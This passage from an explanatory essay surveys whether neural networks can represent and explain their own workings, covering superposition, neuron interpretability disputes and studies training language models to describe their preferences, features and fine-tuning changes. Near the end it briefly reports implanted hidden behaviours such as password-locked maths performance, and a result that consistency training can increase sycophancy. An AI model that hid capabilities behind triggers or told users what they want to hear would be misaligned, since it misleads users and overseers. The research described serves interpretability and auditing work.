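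Instructions for recreating the weights by training would not be shorter than the list of weights, because they would have to include the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, over 400 times as much as the list of weights.

### Compressing the weights

Engineers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits per weight, the list shrinks to 32 billion bits, close to the original model's 28.8 billion bits of storage, but rounding can also reduce how much a model stores. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that 8-bit weights still hold about 2 bits each, while 4-bit weights hold about 0.7.

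| Precision of each weight | List of weights, in billions of bits | Storage, in billions of bits | List divided by storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 128 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 bits | 64 | about 16 | 4 |
| 4 bits | 32 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits halves the gap because the removed bits stored almost nothing. Rounding to 4 bits widens it again because storage capacity then shrinks faster than the list.

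A model at full precision might still be able to memorise a rough version of itself. Morris and colleagues note that models can remain useful with fewer than 2 bits per weight. At 2 bits, a list of 8 billion weights takes 16 billion bits, which is within the model's capacity of 28.8 billion. But memorising the list would change the weights, so the list would describe the model as it was before memorising it.

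Making a new list afterwards might not help. *Linger and Lose* found that models with low-bit weights lose most of their facts about individuals but keep the text's general templates. A memorised list of weights resembles those facts more than the templates, so a new rough version would probably omit it.

### Values without roles

Neither Chang and Lipson nor Premakumar and colleagues tested whether a network represents the function of any of its weights, and a perfect score in either experiment would not have shown that it does.

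Learning a component's role requires observing what happens when it is missing. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built an artificial system of 24 components whose roles were not given to the learner. The learner disabled each component alone and then some pairs, measured how much the system's output changed, and fitted a model to predict the effect of disabling other pairs.

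Components need to be tested in pairs because disabling one that has a backup barely changes the output. If disabling either of two components changes the output by 0.01 but disabling both changes it by 0.30, the extra 0.28 beyond the sum of their separate effects shows that each can stand in for the other. When Tomaszewski increased the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible, the average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The learner recognised backups well but could not reliably identify components that work only in combination.

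This is some knowledge of the components' roles, since it includes which ones the system needs and which can replace each other, but it does not include what any of them computes. The self-model is a separate predictor fitted to the test results, so an outsider who disabled the same components could fit the same one. When the system used the self-model to choose which components to change, it did not do significantly better than a simpler method that used the recorded results directly.

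## Shared neurons: representing more things than there are units

Tomaszewski's self-model was a predictor outside the system it described. A network that has to keep a self-model in its own units seems to run out of capacity. If each of its n units needs another unit to represent it, the self-model uses all n and leaves none to represent the world.

This objection assumes that everything a network represents needs its own unit. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network could instead spread a concept over many units, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Concepts spread this way can share units, so a layer can represent more things than it has units.

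### Five features in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recover the original. Each number stood for a feature of an imaginary input. It was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, a network had to pass five features through two units. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

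Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the pentagon, it is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions further apart. The network reads each feature's amount from the two activations, as in the earlier two-unit example. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the readings for its neighbours B and E are therefore 0.31 instead of 0. Such false readings are called interference.

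The network removes this interference by adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying the function max(0, z). The table shows the readings before and after this step.

| Active features | Stage | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A | After | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Before | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and B | After | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
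| A and C | Before | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A and C | After | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the false readings disappear and A's reading drops to 0.69. The network can correct this drop by making every direction about 1.2 times longer and adjusting the bias to match. The threshold also erases any feature weaker than 0.31. A linear network has no max(0, z) step, so it cannot filter out interference. Elhage and colleagues found that such a network never stores more features than it has units.

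When only A and C are active, the network's output wrongly indicates B alone. A better method of reading the activations would not help, because A and C together produce exactly the same two activations as B alone at strength 0.62. As in the counting proof, two states share one record. This error adds little to the training loss if A and C rarely occur together, which is why superposition appears only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

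### How many directions there are

A layer of n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Suppose we make each direction by randomly assigning +1 or −1 to every unit. In a layer of 1,000 units, two such directions agree on about 500 units, and their overlap is typically around 0.03. An overlap of 0.2 would require them to agree on 600, which is very unlikely by chance.

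By a standard bound, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than 0.2 in either direction is at most 2e^(−n/50). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs among m patterns, so the expected number of pairs that overlap this much is below m² × e^(−n/50). When m = e^(n/100), the expected number is below 1, so at least one set of that many patterns has no such pairs.

| Units in the layer | Directions overlapping by at most 0.2 |
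|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 22,000 |
| 2,000 | at least 480 million |
| 4,000 | at least 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the number of units squares the guaranteed number of directions. (In layers of fewer than about 650 units, the formula guarantees fewer directions than there are units, so it is only useful for large layers.)

A layer of 4,000 units could therefore assign a direction to each of its own units and still have nearly all its directions left to represent the world. The direction for unit 7 would be a pattern over the whole layer, including unit 7, so no other unit would have to be reserved to represent it. Activating the pattern would change unit 7's activation, but only by about a sixty-third of the pattern's strength.

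This step from superposition to self-representation is an inference, because the toy models represented features of synthetic inputs and did not have to represent their own units. A direction for unit 7 would also only label that unit. The network would still have to learn what unit 7 does and connect that knowledge to the label.

### Few features at once

The counting proof still applies to superposition. A thousand yes-or-no features can be on or off in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which take 1,000 bits to tell apart. If at most five features are on at once, there are only about 8 trillion combinations, and 43 bits are enough. The layer saves space in the same way as the three-bit machine that used four of its eight states.

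The saving disappears when many features are active together, because their interference adds up. In a layer of n units with features in random directions, k active features of strength 1 typically add interference of about √(k/n) to every reading. With 4,000 units, 40 active features produce interference of about 0.1, which a threshold can remove. With 4,000 active features, the interference is about 1, as strong as the features themselves. Such a layer could represent the states of a few dozen of its own units at a time, but not all of them at once.

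### Computing costs more than storing

A network also has to do something with the features it stores. Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network can compute absolute values in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on what such computation costs. For a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m features in superposition needs at least on the order of

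m log m weights and √(m log m) units.

The tasks include rearranging features and combining them in pairs with logical operations such as AND. Storing m features can take as few as log m units, again up to a constant factor. Doubling m therefore adds a fixed number of units to those needed for storage, but multiplies the minimum for computation by slightly more than 1.4.

Rearranging features shows where the bound comes from. Suppose a network must move each of m features to a new position. Each of the m! possible rearrangements needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. For a million features, this is 18.5 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the network needs about 5.1 million weights. Two fully connected layers of n units have n² weights between them, so each layer needs about 2,270 units.

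The argument counts bits, so it holds for any activation function. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes ANDs of pairs with on the order of √m × log m units, which is close to the minimum. Trained networks may be much less efficient. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network for a similar AND task that does not approach the theoretical limits, because its designers restricted the number of neurons but not the weights.

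A network with a self-model therefore needs little capacity to name its units, but more to reason about them. Any rule such as "if units 7 and 12 are both active, expect unit 30 to turn off" takes up weights that the network could have used for its ordinary work.

### What a shared unit is for

In the pentagon, let A's direction point along the first unit's axis. The first unit's activation is then 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. An activation of 0.31 could mean B, E or a weak A, and only the second unit's activation distinguishes them, since it is 0.95 for B, −0.95 for E and 0 for A. Saying that the first unit contributes to all five features is correct but explains very little about its role. A more useful explanation has to include the second unit's activation.

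Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Another is that the unit responds to a single concept the investigator has not recognised. A commenter on the post imagines a unit that responds both when a system gets warmer and when two separated gases mix. It looks polysemantic to anyone who doesn't know about entropy, which rises in both cases.

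A unit's role can also depend on how active it is. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that when one neuron in a language model responds to several concepts, each concept tends to activate it within its own range, with little overlap between ranges. A list of the unit's roles could have one entry per range.

Directions may have the same problem. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a direction set aside to name unit 7 might mean something else at another strength. However, the directions were trained to have these effects, so they do not show that a network's own features behave this way.

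### Cleaner neurons than expected

Early studies of language models suggested that very few neurons had a role that people could describe. In one study from 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed that assessment in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

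Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron takes on new roles related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Similarly, a well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars, which researchers took as a sign of hopeless tangling. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

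Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, while in the new version 99 to 100 percent were. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together. If this holds generally, a network with too few neurons represents fewer, broader categories.

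Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends heavily on judgement. It changes with the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines.

### What neurons contribute

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, describes a different test that examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's computation. A language model carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed direction to this stream, so its contribution can change only in size and sign.

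One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not include the name. Describing this neuron by its output is shorter and more informative than describing when it fires.

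Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

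*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

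They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the description could stand in for the neuron. Simulating strong activations from the description alone repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier.

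Work outside Goodfire and Anthropic also supported using neurons as units of study. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

### Objections to the new evidence

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since knowing what each neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model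 works.

The most detailed objection concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in their prediction error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models without mixture-of-experts layers.

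The team also notes that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one group of neurons that processes every token. Counting that group, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. The team has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 percent claim. Its results do not contradict the claim, because a neuron can have one clear role and still be one of 286,000 that a prediction depends on.

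The largest Gemma 3 model would need 286,000 entries to represent completely how it chose one token. By the earlier estimate, if a layer of 4,000 units represented all of them at once, the interference would be more than eight times as strong as the signal.

A language model could have superposition elsewhere even if its neurons were clean. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, the neurons have fairly separate roles but communicate through a shared channel.

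Sharing that channel makes the connections harder to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two components that never act together can still appear strongly connected because their directions in the stream happen to overlap. A list of connections based on a network's weights would include these accidental links along with the real ones.

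### How long a list of roles would be

If Cammarata's proportions are roughly right, a list of roles needs little more than one entry per pole. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.33 million neurons, or 2.66 million poles. With one role for 90 percent of the poles and two for 7 percent, the list has about 2.8 million entries. If each entry is 30 tokens long, at 11 bits per token, the list takes up about 0.92 billion bits. The model's 27 billion weights can store 54 billion bits at 2 bits each.

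| Self-description | Entries | Bits per entry | Total, in billions of bits | Compared with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles of all neurons | 2.8 million | 330 | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| Value of every weight | 27 billion | 16 | 432 | 8 times |
| Whether each pair of neurons interacts | 885 billion | 1 | 885 | 16 times |

The list of roles fits easily because each neuron has about 20,000 weights, whereas each unit in the earlier 16-unit example could store only 8 bits. A language model's weights also already encode the meanings of the words in the descriptions, so it needs no extra storage for a key. The estimate takes its proportions from a different model and omits the attention layers, which move information between tokens, but even a list ten times as long would fit.

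The system doesn't have room to record every possible interaction between its neurons. Most pairs probably don't interact, so a list could skip them, but accidental links in the weights make it hard to tell which pairs to skip. Tomaszewski tested a few dozen pairs by switching them off, but doing this for all 885 billion is infeasible.

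## Language models trained to describe their own mechanisms

A language model has enough storage to hold a list of the roles of all its neurons, but this does not mean that it contains such a list. Several teams have tried to teach language models to describe how they work by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to hidden numerical preferences, then asked the models to state those preferences.

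### Stating hidden preferences

The preferences belonged to 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The experimenters gave each attribute a random score from −100 to 100 for how much it counted. (They call these scores weights, but they are not the weights of the network's connections.)

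Suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes instead of five. He gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, so he prefers high ceilings and smaller floor areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first condo rates 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, so its total is (0.9 × 80) − (0.8 × 40) = 40. The second rates 0.5 and 0.1, so its total is (0.5 × 80) − (0.1 × 40) = 36, and Macbeth chooses the first.

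Each model was given 50 choices by each agent but not the scores. The team then had it make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the scores behind them. These estimates correlated with the intended scores at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

When the team asked the trained models how heavily they weighed each attribute, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the scores that drove their choices. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models couldn't have guessed the scores from common sense, because the scores were random and favoured small condos as often as large ones. They also couldn't have worked out their preferences from their own choices, because they never made choices and stated scores in the same conversation.

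A second round of fine-tuning gave the models the correct scores for half of the agents. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The improvement also extended to preferences that nobody had trained into the models. For 100 new agents making new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80.

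These results leave open whether the models inspect anything when they answer. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model that Macbeth likes high ceilings, which it could then recall like any other fact. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an outsider can also estimate the scores by sampling enough choices, which is how the experimenters measured them. The scores are a good short summary of the model's behaviour, but they don't identify any of the parts that produce it.

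### Three questions about a network's insides

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about internal parts. They call the model under study the target and the model that answers the explainer, which can start out as a copy of the target or as a different model. The explainer learns from answers that the team obtained by other means, for three kinds of question:

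- What does this feature respond to? The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and the correct answers were descriptions from the website Neuronpedia. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a suitable answer is "city names".
- What would happen if one activation were different? The target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The team reruns it with one activation taken from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and records whether the answer changes, and to what. This technique is called activation patching.
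- Would the answer change without part of the input? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and then answers it again without the hint.

For the second and third questions, the team balanced examples where the answer changed with examples where it didn't. Otherwise an explainer could have done well on activation patching by nearly always predicting no change.

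A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and a feature's direction in the residual stream is a list of the same length. Li and colleagues could therefore insert a feature into a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?" They wrote the question with a placeholder for the feature, then replaced the placeholder's numbers with the feature's direction, which the explainer processes as if it were a word. For Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they added a linear projection trained to convert the target's numbers into the explainer's.

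The trained explainers were compared with two simpler methods. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new feature's and repeats its description. The other method inserts the new feature in place of a word in a prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to explain features, and asks what the word means. It does this at five strengths, and only the best answer counts.

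### How well the explainers did

For 1,550 features left out of training, another language model compared each description with the published one and scored it from 0 to 100. The team also tested the explainers on full activations, meaning all the numbers at one point in a text, and on the difference between two such activations. These have no published descriptions, so a separate model used the explainer's description to predict where in a text the direction would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

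| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
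| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama scores only 6 points higher than Qwen on single features but more than twice as high on full activations. Training made less difference on full activations than the first column suggests, since the untrained Llama already scores 43.3, which is 6.4 points below the trained Llama and far above the trained Qwen.

The scores for features may be too low. The team examined 100 descriptions that had scored 0 and judged only about 27 percent to be clear mistakes by the explainer. More often, the published description was wrong or vague. For example, Neuronpedia's description of one feature was technical terms about computation, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

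Llama also needed fewer examples. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the full set, it reached 71 percent of its final score on features, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own.

### Privileged access or a shared code

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence for what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

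The table doesn't fit that hypothesis well. Two other models describe Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B does: Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same layout, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version did much better than Gemma-2-9B itself, scoring 57.1 against 43.5.

Similarity between the models' activations predicts the results better. On the same text, Llama-3-8B's activations were 97 percent similar to Llama-3.1-8B's. The similarity was 85 percent for the instruction-tuned version, 21 percent for the aligned 70B model and 0.1 percent for Qwen. The 70B model was aligned by first training its projection to convert Llama-3.1-8B's activations into its own matching activations. This alone raised its score on features from 63.9 to 74.1.

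A feature's direction has meaning within the target's internal representations, and any model that shares those representations can interpret it. Singh and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space while an outsider has to learn a translation.

In another test, the team put the wrong layer number in the question, and about three-quarters of the words in the explainer's answer stayed the same. This suggests that the answer depends mostly on the feature's meaning and little on its place in the network. The descriptions also cover only what activates a feature, not what the feature changes elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues require an explanation to cover both.

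The other two kinds of question give stronger evidence that a model and an outsider differ. The table shows how often the explainer's whole answer was correct.

| Question | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replaced activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
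| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

A shared code for inserted directions can't explain the results for hints, because those questions contain only text. It doesn't fully explain the results for replaced activations either. When the team gave Qwen the text and the position without the replacement activation, Qwen still got 59.9 percent right, more than Llama did with the activation.

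More likely, the copy of Qwen works out what it would itself answer. To predict the effect of removing a hint, it can answer the question as though the hint weren't there. Plunkett and colleagues call this self-simulation and regard it as a very limited kind of introspection. Self-simulation gives the right prediction without any knowledge of how the answer is produced.

### A stricter definition

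Belinda Li, the study's first author, sets a higher standard in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024). (The printed year must be wrong, since the essay discusses papers from 2025.) She defines a model as introspective if its explanations of itself meet three conditions.

A model's descriptions of itself must be accurate, whether they concern its behaviour or its internal parts, and causally tied to what they describe. If further training makes a medical model less likely to agree with its users' guesses, its account of how it reaches a diagnosis should change too. Li also wants the link to work in the other direction, so that training the model to say it ignores such guesses makes it ignore them.

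The third condition, privileged access, requires the target model to explain itself better than another model that has the same resources and can see the target's inputs and outputs. An advantage that comes only from self-simulation doesn't count, because the other model could run the target and see the same answers. The experiments with hints don't show privileged access in this stricter sense, because the outside explainer learned from examples of the target's behaviour but couldn't run the target on a new question.

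Li and colleagues' results also don't show self-description in the strict sense, because they trained a copy of the model to explain the frozen original. The explainer describes the model as it was before this training, and its training data contain nothing about the weights that changed as it learned to explain.

### Tests on ordinary behaviour

Hints are an artificial case, with one known cause and one possible effect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function with the inputs `max` and `min`. It said `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30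 after the system renamed the inputs `a` and `b`.

Each such experiment yields a question about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour, which the model can learn to answer about itself. To test for privileged access, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 of these questions about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. Each model did as well on questions about the other as the other did on questions about itself.

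Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that on varied questions a model must first learn its general habits and would need more data before any inside knowledge could help. Self-simulation may also be harder here, because to predict how often it will misdescribe a piece of code, a model would have to anticipate many long answers before replying yes or no, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is only one letter.

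*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of an advantage for self-explanation in models without any special training. It compared models' explanations of their own answers with other models' explanations of the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Some of the models had reasoned at length before answering, which may have given them extra information, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't do this.

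Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. In one negative result they cite, models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predicted that of other models.

### Explanations that go out of date

Training a model to explain its own behaviour changes its weights, which can change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. If training on such explanations makes the model stop following hints, it will answer B in both cases, and the explanation will be false.

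Chang and Lipson had the same difficulty with their network that outputs its own weights. Belinda Li lists three options for language models: produce new explanations continuously, refresh them from time to time, or keep the old ones and hope that the model's behaviour doesn't change much.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising it for departing from that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed. When the old explanation no longer fitted, the trained model usually explained its new behaviour correctly. It did so 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements that depended on who was telling the story, and 63 percent for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained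 one.

Guo and colleagues then trained a model on answers to nonsense questions, without explanations of those answers. The model still predicted with 90.5 percent accuracy what removing a hint would do to its answers. A version not trained on these questions predicted the effects no better than chance.

To look for a cause inside the network, they replaced activations at many points and measured the effect on the answer and the explanation. With the penalty, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it. The 0.89 correlation suggests that the model uses much of the same machinery to answer and to explain.

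The researchers propose that the explanations used in training must mostly fit the model's behaviour at the time. When they introduced random errors into some of the explanations, the effect appeared only if at least about 70 percent were correct. Other results fit this proposal less well. Explanations of Llama's behaviour also worked for training Qwen, although the two models' correct explanations agree in only 53 percent of cases, and an experiment with different learning rates produced evidence against the proposal. Each model also learned only one narrow task.

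On Karvonen and colleagues' more varied questions, a similar penalty kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions about itself.

### Changing the model to fit the explanation

A model can also make its explanations true by changing its behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat accurate self-description as one kind of self-consistency, which they define as agreement among a model's answers to related questions. A function φ scores a group of answers, for example 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. One way to train for consistency is to maximise

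ℒ + λ × (average value of φ),

where ℒ measures performance on the ordinary training task and λ sets how much consistency counts.

The first term is necessary because a model can be consistent in trivial ways. A model that answers A to every question and reports that it always answers A is perfectly consistent but useless. Similarly, the network that predicted its own weights correctly could do so only because they were all zero.

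In this framework, training can adjust the descriptions to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the descriptions. Belinda Li sees the second direction as an advantage because it could push models towards mechanisms that people can describe. Premakumar and colleagues' networks may have become simpler in a similar way when they had to predict their own activations. But changing the behaviour doesn't help someone who wants to know how an existing model works, because the training replaces the mechanism they want to understand. Pres and colleagues also cite a 2026 result that consistency training can increase sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models built to study it.

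### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Another line of work asks a model to describe the effects of changes that fine-tuning made to its weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed its behaviour. They showed that a model with the adapter could reveal hidden behaviours and summarise newly learned information.

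*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes how such training works. The researchers first make many versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. They then train a single adapter on all the versions so that each one describes its own behaviour when the adapter is attached. To discourage invented answers, they also train the adapter to prefer the correct description to descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Finally, they attach it to versions it was not trained on.

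This is closer to self-description than the experiments with a frozen target, because the prompt does not contain τ and the changed weights help produce the answer. The result is almost the opposite of a quine, since the model describes what the changed weights do without listing any of them. But it does not describe the adapter's own weights, much as Von Neumann's description left out the chain that carried it.

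In both studies, the researchers knew which behaviours they had implanted in the models used to train the adapter. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines unintended changes, which developers would most need to know about.

### One question at a time

With each of these methods, the model answers one question about one thing at a time. The autoencoders that Li and colleagues used found 131,072 features in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions were available for 31 of its 32 layers. Describing every feature in those 31 layers would take about 4.1 million questions. At the earlier figure of 330 bits per description, the answers would total 1.3 billion bits, or about 8 percent of what the model can store at 2 bits per weight.

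The explainer doesn't have to memorise those answers, because it can produce each one when given the feature. But the features take up far more room than the answers. Each feature is a direction of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the full set takes up 266 billion bits, about twice as much as the model's own weights. The explainer relies on this external record and can't describe a feature it isn't given.

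There is no comparable list of questions about replaced activations, since each combination of text, position and replacement makes a new question. A question about a hint covers one edit to one prompt, and Macbeth's five scores cover only his choice of condos. An adapter's answer describes only the overall effect of all the changed weights, and doesn't cover the weights that stayed the same.

A user who could ask an open question such as "Why did you do that?" would not have to guess the cause first. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer such questions too, with mixed results. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights improved from 59 to 68 percent accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. For the more varied behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do, but misled strong ones because the explanations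 confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

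## Language models reporting on their current internal states

An adapter describes what training changed in a model's weights. A model's current state is harder to ask about, because its activations change with every token. If a model says it is thinking about the sea, we can't tell from the conversation alone whether the answer comes from its activations or imitates the many people in its training text who describe their thoughts.

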